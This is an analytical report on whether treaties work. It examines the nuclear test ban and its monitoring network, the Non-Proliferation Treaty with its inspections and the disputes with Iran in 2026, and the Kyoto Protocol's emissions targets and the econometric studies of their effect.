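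The treaty's negotiators chose this rule, which gave each of the 44 states a veto over its entry into force. International law still obliges signatories not to defeat a treaty's purpose before it takes effect. In September 2016 the five recognised nuclear powers jointly said that a nuclear test would defeat the purpose of this one, a statement cited in the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026). But nobody can demand an inspection until the treaty enters into force.

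Governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature and fewer than a dozen afterwards, according to Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026).

| Country | Known tests | Last known test | Position on the 1996 treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union / Russia | 715 | October 1990 | Ratified 2000, revoked 2023 |
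| Britain | 45 | November 1991 | Ratified |
| United States | 1,054 | September 1992 | Signed only |
| France | 210 | January 1996 | Ratified |
| China | 45 | July 1996 | Signed only |
| India | 3 | May 1998 | Not signed |
| Pakistan | 2 | May 1998 | Not signed |
| North Korea | 6 | September 2017 | Not signed |

The American and British totals both include the 24 tests the two countries conducted jointly, and devices fired together count as one test. Counted this way, there have been ten tests since September 1996, all by states that had not signed the treaty: two by India, two by Pakistan and six by North Korea. No signatory has openly tested since then, but much of the reason may be that states that intended to test were less likely to sign.

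### How the monitoring network works

The CTBTO started building the treaty's verification network without waiting for the treaty to take effect. By July 2026, 307 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories were working and certified. The network uses four methods, each suited to a different place where a bomb might be set off.

Seismic stations record waves that travel through the ground. An underground explosion pushes outwards on the surrounding rock, which produces strong compressional waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock usually slide past each other, which produces stronger shear waves. Analysts compare the two kinds of wave to judge the cause, and use the arrival times at several stations to work out the location. Hydroacoustic stations detect explosions in the sea, and only a few are needed because sound can cross an ocean. Infrasound stations detect explosions in the atmosphere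 from pressure waves too low in pitch for people to hear.

All three methods can detect an explosion but can't show that it was nuclear. Radionuclide stations can, by drawing air through filters and checking for radioactive particles. Many also check for radioactive xenon, a gas that barely reacts with anything and can seep up through cracks from an underground explosion. After North Korea's first test in 2006, a station in northern Canada detected xenon that analysts traced to the test. The gas may take days or weeks to reach a station, or may never escape from the rock.

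The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, where analysts combine the readings and share them with all the signatories. The treaty then provides for consultations between the states concerned and, if those fail, an on-site inspection. The CTBTO rehearsed an inspection in the Namibian desert in November 2026 with about 250 experts. It was the organisation's third large exercise since 2008.

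The treaty's negotiators expected the network to detect explosions of 1,000 tonnes of TNT or more. Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, told Kommersant that it can now detect 500 tonnes anywhere in the world, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima yield. The network detected all six North Korean tests (CTBTO, 2026). It is more sensitive in some places, because analysts can compare a new signal with records of old explosions at the same site. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites an estimate by two experts at an American weapons laboratory that such comparisons could reveal explosions of a few tonnes or less at known test sites. But Floyd said the network would never detect yields close to zero, because its designers did not build it to do that.

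A country can also muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis explained to Michigan Public (2026) that the shock wave spreads out and weakens before it reaches the wall. Less of its energy then passes into the rock, he said, so the explosion looks much smaller to a distant station. In the most effective case on record, in a salt dome, decoupling made the explosion look 70 times smaller. In harder rock, the reduction is about 20 to 40 times, according to a 2012 review by the US National Academies of Sciences that Liang summarises. So a 400-tonne explosion in a good cavity could look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes. A bigger explosion needs a bigger cavity, and digging one is hard to hide from satellites, so the method suits small tests best.

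### Why testing stopped

Most of the decline in testing came before the treaty. Governments carried out 57 tests in 1984 and only one in 1993, and formal negotiations on the CTBT began in January 1994. By then three of the five recognised nuclear powers had conducted their last test to date.

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain each stopped testing for their own reasons. The Soviet Union held its last test on 24 October 1990, setting off eight devices at once on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, according to Comănescu (2026), in *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*. A protest movement in Kazakhstan was forcing Moscow to give up its main test site there, and the Soviet state was falling apart. In 1992 the US Congress imposed a temporary moratorium, a halt that a state declares for itself. The law allowed 15 more tests, but Bill Clinton chose not to carry them out. Britain had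 used the American site in Nevada since 1962, so the American halt stopped British testing too.

The United States could stop explosive nuclear testing because it had other ways of maintaining its weapons. Government laboratories use supercomputers to simulate how warheads explode and age, and check the results against X-ray images, laser experiments and subcritical tests. The United States has conducted 34 subcritical tests since 1992. The programme costs between $10 billion and $16 billion a year, and the heads of the weapons laboratories must certify each year that the arsenal still works without explosive tests. SWP argues that full tests mainly showed that a design worked, while the newer methods also show why. The newer methods do not completely replace full tests, because many of the computer models still depend on data from Cold War explosions, and a country that has conducted few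 tests has less data to check its models against.

That dependence gave the established powers another reason to want a ban. The United States has data from more than a thousand explosions, while China has data from 45, about half of them in the atmosphere. Chinese instruments were also comparatively crude, according to SWP. A permanent halt preserves the American lead. In Losey's *Experts* (2025), American specialists likewise said that a return to testing would let rivals catch up. India, which had tested only once by 1996, objected that the treaty left existing arsenals in place while shutting everyone else out. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the treaty had little depth for the United States and a good deal for China.

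China is the best evidence that the treaty itself made a difference, because it had no moratorium before the negotiations and had more to learn from another test than any other recognised nuclear power. It tested twice in 1996 while its diplomats were negotiating in Geneva, then immediately declared a moratorium and signed the treaty in September. France had paused testing in 1992 but resumed in 1995 for a final series, partly to collect data for simulations, and stopped in January 1996 amid worldwide protests. The approaching treaty seems to have given both governments a deadline to stop testing, but also to have encouraged them to carry out a few more tests first.

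The earlier pause suggests that moratoria alone are fragile. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated, with no treaty and no international network to monitor compliance. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and conducted 59 tests before the end of the year. The American and Russian moratoria of the early 1990s have lasted more than three decades. The treaty is only one difference between the two periods, since the Cold War also ended and simulation improved.

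India and Pakistan provide some evidence that the norm against testing influences even states outside the treaty. Each tested in May 1998, drew sanctions and condemnation, and then declared a moratorium that it has kept, even though neither had gathered much data from its tests. North Korea, which was already isolated, tested five more times after the UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on it in 2006.

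Monitoring also limits what a country can learn from secret tests. According to the National Academies review, explosions below 100 tonnes can help with safety checks and with simple low-yield weapons. Between 100 and 1,000 tonnes, a country could work on better and more compact designs. Testing a modern thermonuclear warhead at anything near full power would require an explosion far above the network's detection threshold. A government that tests can also expect its rivals to respond. The American moratorium law allows the United States to resume testing if another state tests, and Vladimir Putin has said that Russia would test if the United States did. This threat of retaliation may deter testing more than any clause of the treaty. It would exist without the treaty, but it works better when everyone can see who tested first.

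The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) probably got China and France to stop testing when they did, and made it harder for any of the five recognized nuclear powers to start again. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) credits it with having "brought an end to a dangerous, deadly era" of testing, but the dates do not support so large a claim.

### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

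At the end of October 2025, Donald Trump wrote on social media that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes. Days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department would conduct such tests, said that the planned tests "are not nuclear explosions" and involved the other parts of a weapon. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth defended resuming tests as responsible. Putin ordered his officials to prepare the Novaya Zemlya test site in case the United States went ahead.

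On 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, DiNanno accused China of conducting nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, using decoupling to hide them, and preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. American reports had raised suspicions about Chinese testing since 2019, but according to Liang this was the first time Washington had directly accused China of violating its obligations under the test ban treaty. China's foreign ministry called the charge "completely groundless" and said that the United States was inventing a pretext for its own tests.

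The public evidence is a faint signal of magnitude 2.75, recorded at a seismic station in Kazakhstan about 720 kilometres from China's Lop Nur test site. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that watches for nuclear tests, was less sure. He said in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) that the balance of the waves was consistent with an explosion, but that the signal was weak and came from a single station, so it could still have been natural. The CTBTO (2026) said that its network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, both far smaller than a 500-tonne explosion, and that it could not determine their cause from these data alone.

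SWP takes the accusation seriously but finds the evidence inconclusive. The State Department estimated the yield at 10 tonnes of TNT. Rombach reasons that if China decoupled the explosion, meaning it muffled the seismic signal by detonating the device in a large underground cavity, the true yield was at least 200 to 400 tonnes. That is too large for the chemical explosions that states use in permitted experiments. He suggests that the second signal may have come from the cavity collapsing.

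Both steps are open to doubt. The higher yield estimate assumes there was a cavity, so it cannot be evidence for one, and a yield of 10 tonnes would not by itself rule out a chemical explosion. The coordinates that the CTBTO published for the two events are nearly 60 kilometres apart, much too far for an explosion and the collapse of its own cavity, although locations based on such faint signals can be badly wrong. NORSAR also could not pin down where the event took place.

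Satellite images show new tunnels, roads and buildings at Lop Nur, but the United States and Russia have done similar construction at their test sites. Yeaw would not say whether the United States had other intelligence. An inspection might have settled the matter, but neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty that would allow one. The Biden administration invited the other four recognised nuclear powers to send observers to Nevada, but China and Russia declined. In 2023 the head of the American nuclear weapons agency, Jill Hruby, proposed that the United States, Russia and China let each other measure radiation at their subcritical experiments.

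On 30 September 2026, the same agency, the NNSA (2026), set off a large chemical explosion underground in Nevada to improve its ability to recognise small nuclear tests. In *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, Trevithick (2026) reports that the experiment imitated a decoupled nuclear blast, the kind the United States suspects China of hiding.

As of November 2026, no state has carried out a confirmed nuclear test since North Korea's in September 2017. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, said in September 2026 that the Trump administration had taken no active steps towards a nuclear explosion that year, though he believed the White House was still exploring its options. The United States would need six to ten months to prepare a basic test with few instruments, and two to three years to prepare a fully instrumented one.

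Russia's withdrawal of ratification has changed little in practice. Russia says it still observes the moratorium it inherited from the Soviet Union. It hosts 32 of the network's facilities and continues to send their data to Vienna. It completed the last of them in December 2023, a month after it revoked its ratification. But in November Mikhail Ulyanov, its envoy to the international organisations in Vienna, said it would be too optimistic to rule out a return to testing.

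## The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear powers because each had exploded a device before 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. More than 190 states have joined. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never did, and North Korea left in 2003.

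### The bargain and the inspections

The states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, the nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament and to help the other states obtain peaceful nuclear technology. Argentina called this arrangement "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*, and did not join until 1995. The treaty sets no deadline for disarmament and provides for no inspections to verify it.

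Inspectors do check whether states without nuclear weapons keep their side of the bargain. They work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, the body people most often name as a model for an international AI agency. Each of these states declares its nuclear material and facilities to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the state's accounts with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. These checks, known as safeguards, are meant to detect whether a state has diverted a "significant quantity" of material, roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. The agency sets this at 25 kilograms for weapons-grade uranium.

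Until the 1990s, the inspectors mostly checked what states declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they learned that Iraq, a treaty member in good standing, had run a large secret weapons programme, some of it next to buildings they regularly visited. Iraq had a weapon design and may have been less than a year from its first test, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, a 2021 review by Danny Bressler for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank.

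The IAEA's board then decided that inspectors must check whether a declaration is complete as well as correct. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, a separate agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. By the time of the CSIS review, 133 countries had concluded an Additional Protocol, but doing so is still voluntary. The agency also largely missed a reactor that Syria was building in secret and that Israel bombed in 2007.

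### Nine nuclear-armed states

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four countries had them at the time, and nine have them now: the five that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Supporters of the treaty often credit it with keeping the number below what Kennedy feared.

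Kennedy's warning is weak evidence of what would have happened without the treaty. He was describing a possibility rather than making a forecast, and he had reason to stress the danger because he wanted a test ban. Ability is also a poor guide to intention, since dozens of states now have the money and skill to build a bomb but few have done so. Even before the treaty took effect in 1970, the bomb was spreading far more slowly than he had feared. Only China tested a first weapon between his warning and that year, although most analysts think Israel had also built one by then.

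The regime's score on Helm and Sprinz's measure depends heavily on a guess about how many states would have had the bomb without it. Assuming the best achievable outcome was to stop at the five recognised powers, the regime scores 0.80 if the number is 25, 0.43 if it is 12, and zero if it is nine.

### The statistical evidence

Researchers have tried to improve on such guesses by comparing members with non-members. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, the second part of Bressler's review, reproduces a tally of 13 quantitative studies by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu. Six studies found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant link. The studies are hardly independent, since they all examine the same history, in which few governments tried to build a bomb. Those that did kept their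 programmes secret, so researchers disagree about when some programmes began and ended. Coding a few cases differently can change a study's conclusion.

Bressler thinks the main problem in measuring the treaty's effect is the selection effect, which better records would not solve. Some governments joined because they had no interest in a bomb and gave up nothing by signing. Others wanted one but joined under pressure from allies or to get nuclear technology, and inspections then made it harder for them to build one. In some countries, one government joined and a later one regretted it but feared that leaving would reveal its plans. All of these appear in the data only as members, and each has an incentive to claim that it never wanted a bomb. Bressler therefore suggests that the treaty's effect may be a "fundamentally unidentified question", one that the available data can never settle.

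He considers Fuhrmann and Lupu's study, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), the best attempt so far. Using data for 1970 to 2000, they estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, as a measure of its prior willingness to accept the treaty's limits. They then matched members with non-members that had a similar estimated probability and were similar on other measured traits. If prior willingness alone explained members' restraint, the two groups should have sought nuclear weapons about equally often. Instead, the estimated chance that a country pursued them in a given year was 6.65 percent outside the treaty and 1.14 percent inside it.

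That is nearly a sixfold difference, but matching doesn't account for unmeasured traits, as in the IMF dispute, and governments try hard to hide a wish for a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse the direction of their result, though a smaller one could still explain part of the gap. The study is good evidence that membership reduced the pursuit of nuclear weapons, but the size of the reduction is less certain.

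Smith and Spaniel (2021), in *Do nonproliferation agreements constrain?*, tested one way an agreement might work, which is by keeping a country technically further from a bomb. They studied American agreements with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and a declaration between Brazil and Argentina, rather than the NPT itself. They built a measure of nuclear proficiency and compared each country's score with a synthetic control, which uses countries without an agreement to predict how the score would have developed without one. The actual and predicted scores differed little, so the agreements had barely constrained nuclear capacity.

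This finding is compatible with Fuhrmann and Lupu's. Japan can enrich uranium and separate plutonium under IAEA inspection, and the treaty permits both. An agreement that leaves a country's skills intact can still discourage it from using them for a weapon, because inspectors might notice and other governments might respond. But the country could still build a bomb fairly quickly if its government changed its mind.

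Members also seem to respond to one another's compliance. *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), by the political scientist Jeffrey Kaplow, reports statistical tests in which members were more likely to comply when there had been few recent violations. If he is right, part of the treaty's effect depends on governments expecting it to last, and a few prominent failures could weaken it more than their number suggests.

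### Alliances, pressure, cost and demand

American alliances are the main rival explanation. A country that trusts the United States to defend it, if necessary with nuclear weapons, has less need for its own. *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work* (2014), a draft paper, largely credits such alliances for why Japan, South Korea and Taiwan decided not to pursue the bomb. That simplifies the history, because South Korea began a secret programme in the early 1970s, as the United States was withdrawing troops, and dropped it under American pressure. Britain and France also had American protection, but doubted it and built their own weapons.

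If alliances explain most of the restraint, allies' interest in nuclear weapons should grow as their trust in Washington declines. Pacific Forum's *Extended Deterrence and Allied Proliferation in the Indo-Pacific* puts South Korean public support for nuclear weapons at more than 75 percent. South Korea's government has nevertheless stayed in the treaty.

The best evidence for outside pressure comes from the years after India's first nuclear test in May 1974, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Italy, Japan and South Korea had all put off ratifying the treaty, but they ratified it within about two years of the test. Selection does not explain the timing well, since India's success gave other countries more reason to keep open the option of building nuclear weapons. O'Mahoney's *The Smiling Buddha effect* finds that the test strengthened supporters of the treaty in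 the United States and Canada, and that both governments then used threats to get the holdouts to ratify. The pressure came from suppliers and allies, but the treaty gave them a specific commitment to demand.

The Soviet Union also wanted to keep its allies from getting the bomb. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the two superpowers colluded through the treaty, each restraining its own side. Bressler objects that the treaty outlived the Cold War. France and China joined in 1992, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. However, the treaty let France and China keep the nuclear weapons they already had.

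Lack of demand explains better than cost why so few countries have nuclear weapons. Pakistan and North Korea built them while they were poor, and Germany and Japan could have afforded them but built none. South Africa dismantled its small arsenal before it joined the treaty in 1991, and Argentina and Brazil had given up their nuclear ambitions and accepted inspection of all their facilities before they joined. In these cases restraint came before membership, as von Stein found for the IMF article. But Iraq, Libya, Syria, North Korea and Iran all pursued secret nuclear work as members, so membership does not prove that a government doesn't want a bomb.

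The treaty probably made the most difference to governments that were tempted to build nuclear weapons but depended on allies or suppliers who opposed it. Inspections made a secret programme riskier for these governments, and their signed promise not to build weapons made it easier for others to object. Nobody knows how many such governments there were.

### North Korea and the value of detection

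North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. Their measurements did not match its account of how much plutonium it had produced, and in 1993 the IAEA reported the country to the UN Security Council. In 1994 North Korea made a deal with the United States and froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel and the promise of new reactors. The deal collapsed, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

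*The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Peh and Park, 2026) argues that this was not simply a failure of the treaty. Neither the treaty nor the IAEA can punish a violator. Their job is to produce findings that other governments believe and can act on, and they did that in North Korea. But this standard counts North Korea, which now has the bomb, as a success and Iraq, which never got one, as a failure. Detection is useful to the extent that somebody can respond effectively, and by the time North Korea left the treaty, nobody had found an acceptable way to stop it.

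Governments also enforce the rules unevenly. Kaplow finds that violators belonging to more of the regime's agreements are less likely to face costly punishment.

### Iran and the treaty in 2026

Military attacks ended most inspections in Iran. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The inspectors left at the end of the month, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the agency signed an agreement on resuming inspections in Cairo in September, but it lasted only until November, according to the text of an IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. The United States and Israel went to war with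 Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the intense fighting wound down in April.

The treaty's members held their five-yearly review conference in New York from late April to 22 May. It ended without an agreed document, as the two previous conferences had. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators had already removed expressions of concern about North Korea and a call for American–Russian talks to replace New START.

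The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". But the treaty's obligations do not depend on a conference document, and no member left after the failures of 2015 and 2022. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that a single regional dispute caused the deadlock each time, and argues that the conferences should not focus on such disputes.

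The loss of inspections in Iran is more serious. Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. On 13 November 2026, the IAEA reported that it could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran had enriched this material to 60 percent, and a bomb needs about 90 percent. If enriched further, it would be enough for roughly ten weapons by the agency's measure. The IAEA said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, but it did not find that Iran had diverted any. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September but no other site.

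The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years. Twenty-three members voted in favour, and Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*. Russia and China can veto action by the Council.

In September, 130 members of Iran's parliament called for withdrawal from the treaty, saying that "maximum supervision" had brought Iran no security and had helped its enemies choose targets (Tehran Times, *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*). They offered no proof that inspectors had passed on target information, but both rounds of attacks followed IAEA findings. Other governments can now consider that example when deciding how much to show inspectors. KEI's *How the War in Iran Reshapes South Korea and Japan’s Nuclear Strategy* (2026) warns Seoul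 and Tokyo that the ability to build a bomb may alarm a country's enemies without deterring them.

Iran was still a member of the treaty in late November 2026. Article X lets a state leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, as Infobae's *El régimen de Irán acelera un proyecto en el Parlamento para abandonar* (2026) explains. Bills to withdraw were before parliament, and the head of its national security committee said parliament could pass one quickly if the leadership decided to leave, Kommersant reported on 23 November. Foreign ministry spokesman Esmail Baghaei said Iran had made no such decision and would meet its obligations while it remained a member, according to the Russian magazine Profil. Iran was refusing inspectors access to its damaged sites until the war ended permanently and the United States met Iran's terms.

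One member of the committee, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, warned that withdrawal could suggest Iran was moving towards a bomb and help other countries act against it (Khatiri, 2026, *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*). His concern matches Bressler's description of governments that regret joining the treaty but fear what leaving would reveal.

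## The Kyoto Protocol

Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Kyoto Protocol gave two groups of countries different duties. It limited industrialised countries' emissions for the years 2008 to 2012 and set no limits for developing countries, including China and India. The protocol remains the climate regime's main test of binding numerical targets.

### Targets, trading and credits

The protocol set individual targets for 38 countries, covering six greenhouse gases and mostly measured against emissions in 1990. The average was a cut of 5.2 percent. The European Union took on a joint cut of 8 percent and divided it among its members, so Germany had to cut by 21 percent while Portugal could emit 27 percent more. Japan and Canada each accepted a cut of 6 percent and the United States one of 7 percent. Russia and Ukraine only had to stay at their 1990 level, as Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso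 (2015) show in *Did the Kyoto Protocol fail?*

Each target covered a country's total emissions over five years. The environmental group AirClim (2025) contrasts this with the later Paris pledges, which mostly set a level for a single year, 2030. Under Kyoto, a country that had emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and accepted an 8 percent cut received 460 million allowances for the whole period, each worth one tonne. It could offset a year of high emissions with a year of low ones, but a sudden drop in the last year would not bring it into compliance if it had emitted too much in the first four.

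Countries short of allowances could buy them from countries with a surplus. They could also earn credits through the Clean Development Mechanism by paying for projects that cut emissions in developing countries. A similar scheme, joint implementation, covered projects in other countries with targets. Each credit from a developing country let the buyer emit one more tonne at home, so the trade saved money but did not lower global emissions, and it raised them if the project would have gone ahead anyway.

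### A penalty with little force

A country that exceeded its allowance had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30 percent, and could not sell allowances in the meantime. But governments had not yet negotiated targets for the years after 2012, so the penalty would be deducted from an allowance that had not been set. A country facing the penalty could hold out for a looser target, refuse a new target, or leave the protocol. The protocol also required a formal amendment for any binding penalty, but governments adopted this one by an ordinary decision.

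The United States never came under the rule. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that limited American emissions without setting limits for developing countries. Bill Clinton's government signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush withdrew American support in 2001. By 2008, emissions within the country's borders were 17 percent above their 1990 level, according to Inside Climate News' *Rich Nations’ Greenhouse Gas Cuts Canceled Out by Imported Goods*.

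The American withdrawal nearly stopped the protocol from taking effect. At least 55 countries had to ratify it, including industrialised countries that together produced at least 55 percent of all industrialised countries' 1990 emissions. Without the United States, the others needed Russia to reach the emissions threshold, and Russia ratified in November 2004. The protocol entered into force in February 2005, less than three years before the first commitment period began.

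Canada ratified in 2002 but did not cut its emissions to its target. In December 2011 it gave a year's notice that it would withdraw. The withdrawal took effect about two weeks before the first period ended, so Canada never had to buy allowances or accept the penalty. Japan and Russia stayed in the protocol but refused targets for a second period, from 2013 to 2020. By December 2014 only 21 countries had ratified the amendment for that period, which did not take effect until the period's last day.

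### Who complied, and why

All the countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol complied with it. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) examined the final emissions data for the 36 countries that took part fully. Twenty-seven kept their emissions within their targets. The other nine, including Japan, Spain and Switzerland, exceeded theirs and covered the difference with allowances and credits. Their combined excess was only about 1 percent of the average annual emissions that Kyoto capped, according to Climate Home News' *Why it's wrong to label the Kyoto Protocol a disaster*.

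Together, the 36 countries emitted 2.4 GtCO2e a year less than their targets allowed. GtCO2e stands for billions of tonnes of greenhouse gases, converted to the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. Shishlov and colleagues estimated that 2.2 GtCO2e of this surplus, about 92 percent, was "hot air", allowances that former Eastern Bloc countries received for emissions they had already stopped producing when their economies collapsed. Almer and Winkler (2015) note in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies* that by 1997 these countries' emissions were far below the targets they were about to accept, and few people expected emissions to rise back to those levels.

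Shishlov and colleagues point out that the group would still have met its combined target without the hot air, though only just. It would also have met the target if the United States and Canada had taken part and emitted what they did, which would have reduced the surplus by about 1 GtCO2e a year. But the hot air and that reduction together are larger than the surplus, so the group would probably have missed its target with both countries in and no hot air, unless membership had changed what the two countries emitted.

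World emissions of carbon dioxide, the main greenhouse gas, were almost 40 percent higher in 2009 than in 1990. Most of the growth came from countries without targets, so emissions could rise this much even with near-perfect compliance.

### How much Kyoto changed emissions

Climate Home News defends the protocol by comparing results with earlier forecasts. In 1999, a Stanford study using 11 models projected that, without action, western Europe's carbon dioxide emissions would grow by 12 to 55 percent between 1990 and 2010, and Japan's by 20 to 33 percent. The 15 countries that then made up the EU ended about 10 percent below their 1990 level, and Japan about 6 percent above. The targets looked demanding against those forecasts when governments accepted them. But much of the gap between forecast and outcome had causes other than Kyoto. The forecasters did not foresee the 2008 recession, and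 the economist Ralph Winkler says negotiators underestimated how far emissions per unit of output would fall without a treaty.

Researchers have tried to isolate the treaty's effect by comparing countries with targets to countries without them. Selection is a problem here too, because governments chose whether to ratify. *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2012) deals with this by using membership of the International Criminal Court to predict whether a country accepted a Kyoto target. Governments that favour international agreements tend to join both, and court membership should not itself affect emissions. In data on 40 countries from 1997 to 2007, the paper estimates that a Kyoto target reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7 percent.

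But Aichele and Felbermayr also found that the carbon footprints of countries with targets did not shrink. A country's footprint counts the emissions from producing everything it consumes, including imports, and imported emissions rose by about 14 percentage points relative to domestic ones. They concluded that Kyoto had "at best no effect" on world emissions, because production and its emissions had moved to countries without targets. Economists call this carbon leakage. In a companion paper, *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2011), they estimated that targets raised the carbon contained in imports from countries without targets by around 8 percent.

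Trade would have moved some of those emissions even without Kyoto. Inside Climate News reports that Europe's 6 percent cut between 1990 and 2008 shrinks to 1 percent once trade is included. The American increase grows from 17 to 25 percent, so imported emissions rose at least as much in the United States, which had no Kyoto target, as in Europe. Europe's imported emissions are therefore not in themselves evidence of leakage, though this does not refute Aichele and Felbermayr, who compare countries with and without targets.

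Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso used a larger sample of 170 countries from 1992 to 2009. They paired countries that had targets with others whose output, population and emissions were growing at similar rates, then compared how emissions changed in each group. Their preferred estimate was also a cut of about 7 percent, but it depended heavily on how the countries were compared. With all 170 countries and no matching, the estimated cut was about 17 percent, and matching alone brought it down to about 10. They also tried Aichele and Felbermayr's approach, adding two predictors to membership of the court, but a standard statistical test cast doubt on the combination.

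This kind of comparison works only if emissions in the two groups would have followed the same path without the treaty. In Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso's graph of rich countries, emissions in the two groups move together until the early 1990s and then diverge, several years before any country had a Kyoto target. The two economists acknowledge that rich countries might have made the same effort without the protocol.

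### Why the synthetic-control studies disagree

Almer and Winkler thought that earlier divergence explained most of the apparent effect. They also suspected that previous studies had credited the treaty with effects of the Soviet collapse, so they left out eastern Europe. For each of 15 Western countries, they built a synthetic control, the method Smith and Spaniel used for nuclear agreements. Each control was a weighted mix of places without targets, and the mix had closely matched the country's emissions before ratification. They made one set of mixes from countries without targets and another from American states.

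Almer and Winkler found almost no sign that the Kyoto Protocol reduced emissions. With American states as the comparison, Canada's emissions after ratification ranged from 5 percent below its synthetic version to 13 percent above it. Only Belgium had a statistically significant cut, and only in 2005. The results were much the same when they dated the treaty's effect from 1997 or 2004 instead of ratification. The published version, *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies* (2017), reports "very little evidence" of an effect in the main emitting countries. The method could detect a large shock. When they applied it to Poland after 1989, emissions fell steadily further below those of a synthetic Poland made from Illinois and Rhode Island.

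It is less clear whether the analysis could detect a cut of 7 percent. Even before ratification, the synthetic versions made from American states typically missed the real emissions by 2 to 12 percent, with a median of about 7, as large as the effect in dispute. Some of the mixes are also implausible. Synthetic Portugal was entirely Nevada, and synthetic Spain was 93 percent Nevada. By 2010, Norway's emissions exceeded those of its synthetic version by 77 percent of their level at ratification, which is not a plausible result of a promise to limit emissions. Almer and Winkler repeated the analysis without Nevada and Delaware and still found no lasting cut, but an upward error as large as Norway's could easily hide a small cut.

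Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, used a newer version of the method that estimates the effect for many countries together, and found that emissions in the ratifying countries were about 7 percent lower than they would have been without the treaty. Interviewed for Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success*, she attributed the disagreement to other researchers having judged each country separately, although Kyoto was a collective agreement. Pooling countries does help statistically, because their individual errors partly cancel out, making a modest average effect easier to see.

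But it cannot be the whole explanation, because Almer and Winkler also averaged their countries and found that actual emissions were, if anything, slightly above the synthetic ones. The choice of countries and the way each method predicts emissions must matter too. Winkler told Climate Foresight in *No, it wasn't successful* that such comparisons never settle what caused what, and that researchers always end up "comparing apples with pears".

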